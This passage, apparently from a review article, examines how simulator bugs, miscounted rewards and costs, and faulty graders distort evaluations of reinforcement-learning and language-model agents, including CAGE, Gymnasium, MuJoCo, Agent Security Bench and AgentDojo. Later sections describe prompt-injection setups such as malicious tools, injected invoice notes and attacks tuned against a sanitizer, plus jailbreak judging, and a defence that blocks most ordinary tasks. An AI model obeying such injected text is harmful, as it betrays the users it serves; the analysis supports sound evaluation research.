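The discarded orders also led the team to a wrong conclusion about oversight. They had added a scripted supervisor that could see every compromised machine and order a Restore, and tested it against an especially destructive attacker. The supervisor recovered 49% of the extra damage when it supervised KEEP but only 14% when it supervised H-MARL, so they concluded that H-MARL's design was harder to direct. But H-MARL's agents were busy more often, so the simulator had carried out only 36% of the supervisor's orders to them, compared with 60% for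 KEEP. When the supervisor waited until agents were idle, it recovered 59% with KEEP and 67% with H-MARL, a difference that may be chance.

Even without discarded orders, the charge for Restores affects how people read the leaderboard. It accounts for 40 of the roughly 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL, and the contest's published reward tables don't list it.

### Simplified worlds and wrong worlds

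Every simulator leaves things out, and an omission that the designers chose is a simplification, not a bug.

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 66 prominent papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. They judged that 12 (18.2%) tested agents in contrived or overly simple environments, and that another 15 (22.7%) made some effort at realism but not enough. They also found modelling errors in 23 papers, six of them minor. That category includes conceptual mistakes, such as treating unrelated decisions as a sequence, so 23 is not a count of papers with software bugs. Reading the papers would not have revealed most coding errors.

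Leaving out a difficulty can greatly inflate results. McFadden and colleagues trained an agent to find database vulnerabilities in web applications. It found 88.5% of them when the applications didn't filter their input, and 41.1% when they did.

The same team also changed who moves first in MiniCAGE, a fast reimplementation of the second CAGE contest in which the best possible score is zero. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained with the attacker moving first dropped only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order changed. Real attackers and defenders don't take turns, so neither order is an error. Searching for bugs would therefore not have revealed that the first defender's good score depended on the turn order.

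### What safe behaviour in a faulty world shows

If a simulator has a bug, an agent that breaks a safety rule in 1% of simulated runs might break it more or less often in the world the designers meant to build.

In any run where the faulty simulator and a correct one would have produced the same events, the agent would have seen the same things and done the same things, so the verdict carries over. Let $\delta$ be the largest chance, at any step the agent reaches, that the two simulators give different results. In a run of $T$ steps, the chance of at least one difference is at most $T\delta$, so the violation rates in the two worlds satisfy

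$$|p_{\text{faulty}} - p_{\text{correct}}| \le T\delta$$

An episode in the fourth CAGE contest has 500 steps. If the simulators differ once in 100,000 steps, the bug can shift the rate by at most half a percentage point. If they differ once in 10,000 steps, the limit is five points, and when the measured rate is 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0% to 6%. These are worst-case limits, since many differences are as harmless as LIBERO's sunken objects.

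But $\delta$ depends on where the agent goes, and training can send the agent to exactly the places where the simulator is wrong. In an extreme example, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained neural networks to predict how a four-legged robot moves, then used them as simulators for training walking controllers. The networks were accurate on recordings they hadn't seen, but the 10,000 rows of recorded data included no falls for them to learn from.

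Most of the controllers that failed had looked almost perfectly safe in training. They fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in physics. Their simulated movements were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original authors' controller. The simulators' accuracy on ordinary walking therefore did not show that they were accurate on the movements the controllers had learned.

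One response is to restrict the agent to actions the simulator models accurately. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) does this with a robotic fish. When the learning algorithm could command the simulated fish's motor directly, it produced a rapid oscillation that the real motor doesn't reproduce. The researchers then let it adjust only a handful of swimming parameters, so the simulator only had to be accurate for the movements those parameters allow. They never ran the unrestricted controller on the real fish, so the experiment doesn't show how badly it would have performed. A safety result for a restricted agent also applies only while the restriction stays in place.

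A simulator with bugs can still provide good evidence about an agent's choices. If a language model reads a rule against deleting files and never calls the delete tool, a bug inside that tool doesn't weaken the evidence that the model followed the rule in that situation. The bug matters if the model does call the tool and the test then reports that no files were lost. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs a record of both what the agent tried to do and what the simulator did. In the fourth CAGE contest, the standard record shows an agent as sleeping when its order was discarded.

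## Silent errors in rewards, costs, episode ends and logs

A simulator can move every object correctly and still report the wrong result. Researchers then train or judge the agent using numbers that don't match what happened. The program doesn't crash or print a warning, and the numbers are wrong even if the agent never finds or exploits the bug.

### What the environment reports after each step

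Much reinforcement-learning code uses Gymnasium, an open-source library that defines how an environment and a training program exchange data. Along with each observation and reward, the environment returns two flags for the end of an episode and a dictionary called info for everything else. The termination flag marks an episode that ended because of something that happened in the task, such as the robot falling over, while the truncation flag marks one that ran out of time.

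Gymnasium's predecessor, Gym, had a single flag, "done", for both termination and truncation. The maintainers split it because, according to the Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes*, most deep reinforcement learning implementations incorrectly treated "done" as equivalent to termination.

Reporting a time limit as a termination can make an agent's future look safer than it is. Suppose the trainer, the program that collects the data and updates the agent, is learning to predict future cost. At an ordinary step, its target is the cost just incurred plus the discounted prediction for the next state, $c_t + \gamma \hat{C}(s_{t+1})$. At a true ending, the target is just $c_t$ because nothing follows. A robot that would incur a cost of 0.1 at every step indefinitely has a future cost of $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the environment reports the time limit as a termination,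 the target at the last step is 0.1. The agent's observations don't include the time limit, as the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* points out, so the last step looks like any other and the false target also lowers the prediction for ordinary states.

Reporting a truncation as a termination can also cause false alarms, because a tester who counts terminations as falls would record a fall for a robot that stayed on its feet for the whole episode. Until version 3, Gymnasium's CarRacing environment made the opposite mistake of reporting a completed track as a truncation, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026).

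Automatic resets can also cause errors in measured costs. Trainers usually run many copies of an environment side by side and restart each copy as soon as its episode ends. In one common arrangement, the step that ends an episode returns the first observation of the next one and stores the real last observation in info. In *The Value of Autoresetting*, pseudo-rnd-thoughts calls this same-step mode. OmniSafe, a library for safe reinforcement learning, works this way. Code that calculates a cost from the returned observation would be using the wrong episode. For example, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 if a cleaning robot is still carrying undelivered dirt at the final step. A harness that checked for dirt after the reset would presumably find none and never record the cost.

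A bug of this type affected AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot walks to a goal. In one mode, the goal moves each time the robot reaches it. The code moved the goal before calculating the reward, so the reward was always zero, even when the robot succeeded. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2024) for its robotics environments list the fix under September 2023.

Sometimes a reset leaves part of the old episode behind. In the AIcrowd forum thread *Dynamic normalization inside the env*, a contest participant reported losing about 15% of the reward when running the same trained agent in a fresh copy of the environment. The participant found that resetting the environment did not restore its storage capacity, and the organizers fixed the bug. Logs can also keep old data. Kyu3224 reported in *Termination Overcounting Caused by Missing Log Buffer Reset in manager_based_rl_env.py* that the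 robot simulator Isaac Lab kept termination counts in its log until the next reset, so the training software counted the same ending repeatedly. If those endings were falls, the robot would look less stable than it was.

### Staying below a cost limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, small counting errors can decide whether an agent counts as safe. The agent maximizes its expected total reward, subject to the condition that its expected total cost stays at or below a limit $d$:

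$$\max_\pi V^\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^\pi(s) \le d$$

In *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) run each trained agent for 128 episodes and call it safe if its average total cost per episode is below $d = 25$.

Suppose an agent touches a hazard on 24, 27, 25, 26 and 26 steps in five episodes, and each touch adds a cost of 1. The average cost is 25.6, so the agent fails. If a bug drops one touch from every episode, the harness records 23, 26, 24, 25 and 25, and the agent passes with an average of 24.6. Running 128 episodes instead of five wouldn't remove this error. If a bug omits $k$ units of cost per episode, every agent whose true average cost is at least the limit $d$ but less than $d + k$ wrongly passes.

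Results this close to the limit are common. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) includes an experiment with four methods on six tasks, all with a cost limit of 20. Of the 24 average costs, five are above the limit by less than one unit (20.25 to 20.78), and another five are below it by less than one unit. A bug that miscounted cost by one unit per episode could move any of these ten averages across the limit.

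This clustering results from the way many methods train agents. They multiply the cost by a penalty weight, which they raise when the measured cost is above the limit $d$ and lower when it is below. If breaking the rule helps the agent earn more reward, the measured cost tends to settle near $d$. PPO-Lag, a standard method of this kind, ended with costs between 18.50 and 20.78 on all six tasks. If the code omits $k$ units of cost per episode during training, the true cost will tend to settle at $d + k$, and a test that uses the same code will show the agent at the limit.

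If the cost always reads zero, the penalty weight does not rise, the agent trains as if there were no rule, and the test still reports a perfect safety record.

An agent may keep choosing unsafe actions even when the environment detects the violations. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small counterexample for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. A safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, an unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost limit is 0. The learned model has never been trained on the unsafe event, so it predicts zero cost for both actions, and the agent chooses the unsafe one. The real environment records the violation, and the penalty weight rises after every update. But the weight is multiplied by the predicted cost, which is zero for both actions, so the unsafe action still scores 1 higher.

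Code can also use the wrong definition of total cost without raising an error. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint with discounted cost, in which later steps count for less, but report undiscounted cost. They disclose this, and it's a common choice, but the two totals can differ a lot. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 0.025 on each of 1,000 steps adds up to 25 without discounting and about 2.5 with it. A program that compared the discounted total with a limit meant for the undiscounted one would pass agents whose undiscounted cost was ten times the limit.

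### Faults inserted on purpose

In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) used mutation testing, deliberately inserting such errors to find out what would reveal them. They sent all data between the environment and the trainer as explicit messages so that they could change one value in transit. Their runs were deterministic on one machine, so they could compare each faulty run with a correct run that used the same random seed.

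The experiments used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train agents on four simulated tasks: Pendulum, the running robot HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, and Pusher, in which an arm pushes an object to a goal. They covered 21 kinds of fault, plus two more on Hopper. Some faults replaced an observation, action or reward with zero, with the value from the previous step, or with the value from another copy of the environment. Others rounded a number, signaled a false episode end, left out a time limit, reported a time limit as a termination, or skipped a step and filled in its result. Each fault was applied to one value, to 1% of values and to every value it could affect, with two further levels on Pendulum. With three seeds, that made 900 runs. Two further faults altered only the trainer's log.

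Many developers check an environment by seeing whether the agent learns. Gou and Lu had relied on this themselves, requiring each run to improve its reward by a minimum amount. When up to 10% of values were wrong, this threshold caught at most one run in ten on any task. A second check flagged runs whose final reward was more than three standard deviations from that of ten correct runs, and it caught at most 21%.

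| Task | Median change in final reward from one wrong value | Standard deviation between seeds | Runs below the improvement threshold when every value was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 15 | 11 | 43% |
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 146 | 35% |
| Hopper | 197 | 259 | 48% |
| Pusher | 0.7 | 1.9 | 33% |

A single wrong value changes the outcome because training magnifies small differences. But a different random seed changes it by about as much or more, so the error's effect looks like normal variation between runs.

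The most misleading log came from setting every reward to zero. On Pendulum and Pusher, rewards are negative and zero is the best score, so the log showed perfect scores. In a correct environment, the same agents scored between −1,196 and −1,639 on Pendulum and between −99 and −129 on Pusher. Safety costs have the same problem because zero is the best result and also what a broken counter returns.

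Gou and Lu also conclude that these silent faults mostly change the record of a run rather than the quality of the agent. They ran every final agent for 50 episodes in a fresh, correct environment. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both reward checks, 723 produced agents that scored no more than three standard deviations below the correct runs. The other five were all on Pendulum, and Gou and Lu say they had too few correct runs to rule out rare bad seeds. Three standard deviations is a lenient threshold, so some of the 723 agents could still be moderately worse.

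That is reassuring for someone who trains an agent and then tests it with separate, correct code, but much less so when the fault is in the test, because the numbers the test records are the results. Faults in rewards or logs changed the numbers that the trainer reported, and if they affected only one of two methods, a reader would mistake the error for a difference between the methods.

The experiments also leave out the conditions that matter most for safety costs. All four tasks give a reward at nearly every step, and Gou and Lu warn that their result may not hold when rewards are sparse, as costs often are. In the navigation tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses, the cost is 1 only when the robot touches a hazard, so one lost value can be a large share of the total. Gou and Lu also inserted no faults into `info`, where some environments put the cost. According to MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost,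 Termination, and Step Information*, for instance, the simulator returns a cost of 1 in `info` for each crash with a vehicle. Gou and Lu used only three seeds, one training algorithm and simulated tasks, which further limits the findings.

### Keeping a record on both sides

Gou and Lu recommend a step ledger. A small program around the environment records each observation the environment gives, each action it receives and everything it returns. A second program records what the trainer sends and receives. If the two records differ at any step, an error occurred between the environment and the trainer.

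Gou and Lu kept a ledger for 585 of the faulty runs, on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher. It caught every fault and found the first wrong step and field each time. It raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault. The perfect detection rate follows from how Gou and Lu define these faults, as differences between the two sides, which any accurate comparison would find. The experiment does show that the method is practical. The ledger added a median of 3% to training time on Pendulum, needed no correct run for comparison, and still worked with the environment on a laptop and the trainer on a workstation. On Hopper, the records took up 150 megabytes per run.

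In 12 runs on Hopper, the ledger detected a fault that had no effect on the trained agent. The fault changed the last observation before a fall, which this trainer never reads. Another trainer might read it, so testing only the trained agent can miss a fault that would matter with different training software.

A simpler record, kept next to the environment, lists only the number of episodes and the length and total reward of each. It revealed every fault in the trainer's log and most faults that changed a reward, but it did not reveal altered observations or actions. It has to be on the environment's side because a similar record on the trainer's side received the same wrong values as the trainer and revealed only the log faults.

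### Faults in published libraries

Gou and Lu found several such faults in software that researchers use. When copies of an environment restarted in same-step mode, the tool that records episode statistics in Gymnasium 1.3 lost the first reward of every episode after the first in each copy. They demonstrated this with an environment that gives rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in each episode, so every episode should total 15 points over 5 steps. With two copies and three episodes each, Gymnasium logged two episodes correctly and the other four as 14 points over 4 steps. A cost counter with this fault would miss any violation on the first step of those later episodes, which could produce the uncounted hazard in the example above.

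The maintainers fixed the error in version 1.4. Until then, a careful user would have had little reason to suspect it, because the Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* into restart modes lists the tool as supporting same-step mode. The release notes also show that the maintainers had already corrected the tool's episode lengths in 2024, after an earlier change to how environments restart.

Gou and Lu collected other cases from bug reports, mostly in multi-agent libraries, where agents that take turns or leave early complicate the bookkeeping. Tianshou 0.4.2 dropped rewards that an agent earned while its opponent was moving, which could include the penalty for losing if the opponent won on that move. A widely used wrapper for the combat game SMACv2 trained on dead agents' steps. RLlib 2.53 logged one agent's reward instead of the sum for several. Gou and Lu's own specification also had a gap that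 caused the server to log a total reward of zero for a program that followed it correctly.

### Contact forces that were always zero

A step ledger can't detect an error inside the environment, because the environment sends the wrong value and the other side receives it unchanged. Gymnasium's best-known robot tasks, which run on the MuJoCo physics engine, had several errors of this kind. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used these tasks.

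In June 2019, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* (pratikac, 2019) reported on GitHub that 84 of the 111 numbers a four-legged robot observes were always zero. These numbers were supposed to be the forces on its body from contact with the ground and other objects. A reply traced the problem to MuJoCo 2.0, which no longer ran the function that calculates these forces unless the robot model included certain sensors, so the environment read zeros. Nearly three years later, *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported that the values stayed at zero for 10 million random steps.

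The forces also determine the contact cost, which is subtracted from the reward when the robot hits things too hard. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, a bug in version 4 of this Gymnasium task made the contact cost always zero. Version 5, released in October 2024, fixed the bug. A humanoid robot trained on version 4 therefore had no direct incentive to avoid hard impacts, and anyone who read the contact cost as a measure of impacts would have concluded that there were none.

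For the four-legged robot, the effect on total reward was probably small. Under the settings on the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, the deduction is 0.0005 times the sum of the squares of 78 force values, each limited to between −1 and 1. The deduction therefore can't exceed 0.039 per step, while the robot earns 1 point per step for staying healthy.

The maintainers' first attempted repair involved another measurement error. In version 4, they left contact forces out of the four-legged task by default because agents seemed to do worse with them. A December 2022 discussion, reproduced in Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, shows that they had compared two different reward functions. Only the version with the forces subtracted the contact cost, which lowers the score even if the robot moves the same way. One maintainer agreed that the justification had been wrong.

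Both pages also confirm that the environments gave the reward for being healthy even when the robot was not. By default, an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the mistake added one extra reward per fall, which was 5 points for the humanoid and 1 for the four-legged robot. On the four-legged task, the `info` entry meant for the penalty on large movements sometimes held the contact cost instead. A researcher who added up that entry to measure how roughly the robot moved would have mixed the two.

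Users in the 2019 thread disagreed about how the zero forces affected published results. One argued that comparisons between methods on the same version should still be valid, but that comparisons across versions were pointless. Another worried that the missing forces might change which of two algorithms performed better. No experiment in the thread settles this. The Farama Foundation now recommends version 5 as the one with "the least bugs" and keeps version 4 available so that researchers can reproduce older results, including the errors.

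## Impossible tasks and graders that give the wrong verdict

A test can give a false picture of an agent even when the environment simulates its world and records every number correctly. This happens when the agent never had a fair chance at the task or the grader checks for the wrong thing. The clearest case is Agent Security Bench, where the attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from about two thirds to under a tenth when researchers changed one step in the harness.

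### A tool that the harness added to the plan

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks on language-model agents and defences against them. One group of tests covers prompt injection through tool output. The agent receives a role, a user request and a list of tools, one of which belongs to the attacker. It writes a plan with at least two steps and names the tools it wants for each. The harness then runs the plan, and the benchmark counts the attack as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tool.

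Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that the harness also edited the agent's plan before running it. In their example, the agent plays a financial analyst assessing an investment in a new sector. It can choose from a market-data tool, a portfolio tool and the attacker's tool, which applies for loans. The agent planned to use the market-data tool in one step and the portfolio tool in the next. The harness then rewrote both steps to list all three tools, and the record looked as if the agent had picked the attacker's tool twice.

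A successful injection should mean that malicious text changed what the agent did. Here the harness had already gotten the tool into the plan, which was part of what the attack needed to do, but the grader attributed the result to the attack.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed the edit and let the agent choose from the full list, which still included the attacker's tool. Their summary table shows a drop from 73.58% to 9.25% for GPT-4o, but it compares two different conditions. According to the detailed results, they measured the 73.58% with a defence that marks off tool outputs with special characters, and the 9.25% without a defence. The original rate without a defence was 67.50%.

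| Model, no defence | Attack success, original harness | Attack success, repaired harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.9% | 10.8% |

GPT-4o had looked like the easiest of the three models to hijack, but after the repair it was the hardest, though only slightly harder than Qwen3 8B. The other two models' results changed much less, so GPT-4o's eightfold drop can't be used to correct other results from the benchmark.

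### How much of the old figure measured the agent

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that most of the original attack success came from the benchmark rather than a weakness in the agent. They overstate the effect of adding the attacker's tool when they write that it effectively forces a success. In their own results, Qwen3 8B used the tool in only 13.9% of runs, even when the harness had put it in every step.

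Another experiment in the paper helps break down the 67.5%. It tested a defence called the Sanitizer, a second language model that reads each tool output and removes suspicious instructions before the agent sees them. With the Sanitizer on and the original harness still adding the attacker's tool, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.3%. If the Sanitizer removed nearly all the malicious text, then about 16 points of the original rate came from the tool being in the plan, and the other 51 needed the text as well. The old figure therefore did capture a real weakness in GPT-4o, its tendency to obey injected text that recommends a tool it has already been given, but this weakness is much narrower than the one the benchmark reported.

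The repaired figure may be wrong in the other direction. In the published example, the agent chooses its tools before it reads any tool output, so the malicious text can't affect the choice. If every run works this way, 9.25% mostly reflects how often GPT-4o picks the attacker's tool because of its description. Neither number measures how often the text would hijack an agent that could choose a new tool at any time. Running the original harness with the added tool but no malicious text would have separated the effect of the description from the effect of the text more cleanly than the Sanitizer does.

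Llama's results have a different explanation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues observed that it often called every available tool at every step. Such an agent uses the attacker's tool whether or not the harness adds it, and probably whether or not it has read the malicious text. Llama also got a perfect score on the users' tasks this way when there was no attack, because the benchmark's tools return the same output whatever input they get, and its grader only checks that the agent called the expected tools, in any order. Llama's 100% for usefulness and 53% for vulnerability may therefore both measure the same indiscriminate tool use.

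It is debatable whether the added tool was a bug. Zhang and colleagues' threat model lets the attacker add tools to the agent's toolkit, and they define success as the use of those tools, so the grader followed its specification. But adding a tool to the toolkit, which the repaired version still does, is different from writing it into the agent's plan. A real attacker might get a tool into the toolkit by publishing a malicious one. Writing it into the plan requires control of the agent's own software, and an attacker with that control would hardly need prompt injection.

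### A bill with nothing to pay

The faults in AgentDojo, the sandbox of simulated offices and bank accounts described earlier, mainly affected utility under attack, which it reports alongside the attack success rate. Utility under attack is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes while an attack is in progress. Debenedetti and colleagues use it to measure resistance to denial of service, meaning attacks that stop the agent from doing its job.

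In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The harness was supposed to insert the attacker's text into the bill, but it replaced the whole bill, including the amount and the account to pay, with that text. Even an agent that ignored the attack could not have paid. In the run that Bhagwatkar and colleagues reproduce, the agent fell for the attack and then reasonably asked the user for the missing details. The grader would have failed it on the user's task whether or not it fell for the attack.

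Other tasks were possible but had graders that were too strict. One task asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. The grader required Alice's inbox to have grown by exactly one message. In some runs, the attacker's goal was also to send Alice a message, so an agent that did both sent two messages and was marked as failing the user's task.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the attack text so that it no longer overwrote anything important, and rewrote the graders to check the content of the agent's actions. GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. The gain was largest in the Slack tasks, from 65.1% to 84.8%, and was between 8 and 9 points in the other three domains. Llama 3.3 70B gained about 11 points and Qwen3 8B about 8. Without an attack, GPT-4o's utility barely changed, from 83.0% to 82.0%, as expected if the repairs affected only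 tasks that the attack text had spoiled.

The attack success rate also barely changed, from 34.2% before the repairs to 34.3% after. AgentDojo's original results were roughly right about how often attacks succeed, but they exaggerated how much damage an attack does to ordinary work.

The repaired grader may also be faulty. Bhagwatkar and colleagues print the transcript of a run of the Alice task that failed under the old grader and passes under the new one. The only message the agent sends to Alice is the attacker's link, and the summary appears only in the agent's reply to the user. If the transcript is complete, the run should still fail, although not for the reason the old grader failed it.

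### Repairs by people with something to sell

Bhagwatkar and colleagues were promoting their own defence, the Sanitizer, in the same paper, so their repairs could have favoured it, but the repairs reduced its measured benefit. The Sanitizer lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o by 51 points on the original Agent Security Bench but by less than 7 on the repaired version, because far fewer attacks succeeded there even without it. On AgentDojo, it raised utility under attack by 7 points on the original version and by less than half a point on the repaired one. Part of the original gain probably came from strict graders that failed the user's task if the agent sent any extra message, so blocking the attack also allowed the task to pass.

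The conflict of interest matters more for the paper's claim that the defence achieves "perfect security" on public benchmarks. The Sanitizer brought AgentDojo's attack success to almost zero, but those attacks were written before the defence existed. When the same team used disguised attacks and others that a language model revised in response to the Sanitizer, 30% succeeded in the Slack domain. The team reports this result and blames the benchmarks for using attacks that are too easy.

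The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body and formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, had already found faults in AgentDojo. CAISI was independent and had no defence to promote. It spent several days improving AgentDojo for a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, mentions "various bugs" in the default scenarios but gives no scores from before and after the repairs. The catalogue entry for its corrected code, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, adds that the team removed some low-quality tasks and that AgentDojo's makers had adopted most of the fixes.

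That adoption is the closest thing to a reply from the makers, and it suggests that they accepted most of the corrections. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues still found spoiled bills and miscounted messages when they tested a version with 949 runs, up from the original 629. The increase probably means that this version already contained the attack tasks CAISI had contributed.

At least for AgentDojo's attack success rate, the choice of attack has mattered far more than any bug that people have found and measured. In CAISI's study, CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks aimed specifically at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the success rate in the office domain rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with the best new one.

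### Attacks that changed the task or never arrived

The overwritten bill is an example of a more general mistake, in which the attack changes the task it is supposed to disrupt. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invoice. If someone adds a note to the invoice with an instruction to pay a different account, the correct payee is still the original one, so an agent that follows the note has been fooled. But if someone changes the payee in the trusted record itself, an agent that pays the new account is correctly following the record. A test that counts both as hijackings will wrongly classify some obedient agents as compromised.

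The team measured the effect on 64 simulated tasks with four small language models. Alongside genuine attacks, they built cases in which a trusted fact had changed. They scored the same stored runs under different rules for what counts as a valid test. One common rule accepts any altered text whose embedding, a numerical representation in which similar texts lie near each other, is close to the original's. Under that rule, attacks on Mistral, one of the four models, succeeded at least once on all 64 tasks. When the team also required the task to be unchanged, the count fell to 26, because every success on the other 38 tasks had come from a changed fact.

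But 26 was too low, because the similarity rule had also rejected more than half of the genuine attacks, since a long malicious note alters the text more than a swapped name does. When the researchers removed the rule and kept only the check for an unchanged task, the count was 48. They constructed the cases themselves, so these numbers show that the choice of rule can change a result, but not how often it does so in published benchmarks.

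Shahriyar and colleagues found that the same mistake could occur in AgentDojo. In its Slack domain, one of the places where a harness can insert attack text is also the identifier that the tools use to find a channel. When the team inserted text in every available place, the stored correct solution failed in 40 of 132 cases because it used the channel's old name. Protecting the identifier made all the stored solutions work again.

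They also checked whether the agent ever saw the attack, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. Of the 2,592 runs with malicious text somewhere in the environment, only 1,089 (42%) had that text in the agent's tool outputs. In the rest, the agent never opened the email or page that contained it, and the run counted as a failed attack. This lowers the attack success rate in the same way as runs that break before the dangerous step.

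AgentDojo's security graders reported no attacker success in any of 576 runs without malicious text, which puts their false-alarm rate for ordinary runs below about half a percent. They could still make errors in runs with an attack, where the agent may do something that resembles the attacker's goal.

A defence can also get a good security score by stopping the agent from doing its job. Bhagwatkar and colleagues added attacks to τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and tried a detector that blocks suspected injections. Attack success fell from 56% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 52% to 7%. They criticise InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark, for not measuring task completion, because a defence like this could score as well on it as one that leaves the agent useful. Some of InjecAgent's attacks are also so innocuous in the context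 of the user's request that an agent has little basis for recognising them as hostile.

### Failed runs that should have passed

Someone found each of these faults by looking closely at one benchmark. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how common wrong verdicts are. They rejudged 150 public runs that graders had marked as failures, using the full record of each run. The runs came from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software.

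Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately labelled every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers. For the other 46, the final label is the one the two models agreed on.

| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
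|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business forms) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 23 of the 150 failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen were grader errors, where the agent had done the task. In WebArena, for instance, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked as failing because its answer didn't match the expected text. The other seven were broken tasks that no agent could have completed as released. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery, and an AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant ran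 into a search engine error and then a test meant to keep out bots.

The pattern fits how the benchmarks work. WebArena compares answers with stored text, so it rejects answers with unexpected wording. AssistantBench depends on live websites, which change. WorkArena checks specific fields in a database, which leaves less room for valid alternatives. But the samples are too small to rank the benchmarks with confidence. WorkArena had no errors in 24 runs, but its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, and WebArena's could be as low as 10%.

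The human and model auditors also disagreed with each other. On the 104 runs that all four labelled, the share they called wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. These runs were harder than average because they included all the disagreements, but the spread shows that the 15.3% figure depends partly on who is judging. It also depends on what the auditors can see. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, one model detected 8 grader errors instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

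The 15.3% can't serve as a general correction, because the share of failures that are grading errors rises as agents improve. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct solutions. An agent that solves 50 of 100 tasks has 2.5 solutions wrongly rejected and fails the other 50 tasks, so about 5% of its recorded failures are grading errors. An agent that solves 90 has 4.5 solutions wrongly rejected and fails only 10 tasks, so the share is about 31%.

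Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so their study can't show whether the benchmarks underrate agents overall. If an agent has a recorded success rate of 60% and 10.7% of its failures were really successes, as in the audit, correcting them would add about 4 points. But if a tenth of its recorded successes were false, correcting those would subtract 6 points, and the true rate would be below the published one. False passes do occur. On τ-bench, for example, even an agent that does nothing passes some tasks.

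The audit covers ordinary office and web skills, not safety violations. Its findings matter for safety mainly when someone uses a low score to argue that an agent can't yet do something dangerous. An unsolvable task in a test of hacking ability makes a model look less dangerous than it is. The benchmark ExploitGym also had unsolvable tasks.

### Judges of harmful answers

Tests of whether a model will help with harmful requests usually rely on another model to judge whether the output is harmful, because the output is text and there is no database or file to check. Testers use such judges to score jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Most of the flags audited in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were false alarms, but more recent measurements of other judges show that their errors are mostly failures to flag harmful text.

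*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares models' resistance to jailbreaks using three automated evaluators combined. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the combined verdict matched the human label 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. By the formula given earlier, if half of all jailbreak attempts on a model succeeded, the recorded rate would be about 39%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 9%, so the leaderboard understates the vulnerability of any model with a higher true rate.

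The evaluators also missed a larger share of successful jailbreaks in biology (33%) than in cybersecurity (11.4%). A model that gave in to half the attempts in both fields would seem to do so about 34% of the time in biology and 44% in cybersecurity. A developer with limited time might then work on cybersecurity first, although the model was no safer in biology.

The leaderboard's team rechecked the answers on which people and evaluators disagreed, without showing reviewers the earlier labels. This is a sensible way to catch human mistakes, but it misses any answer that both misjudged, so the true error rates could be higher than the published ones.

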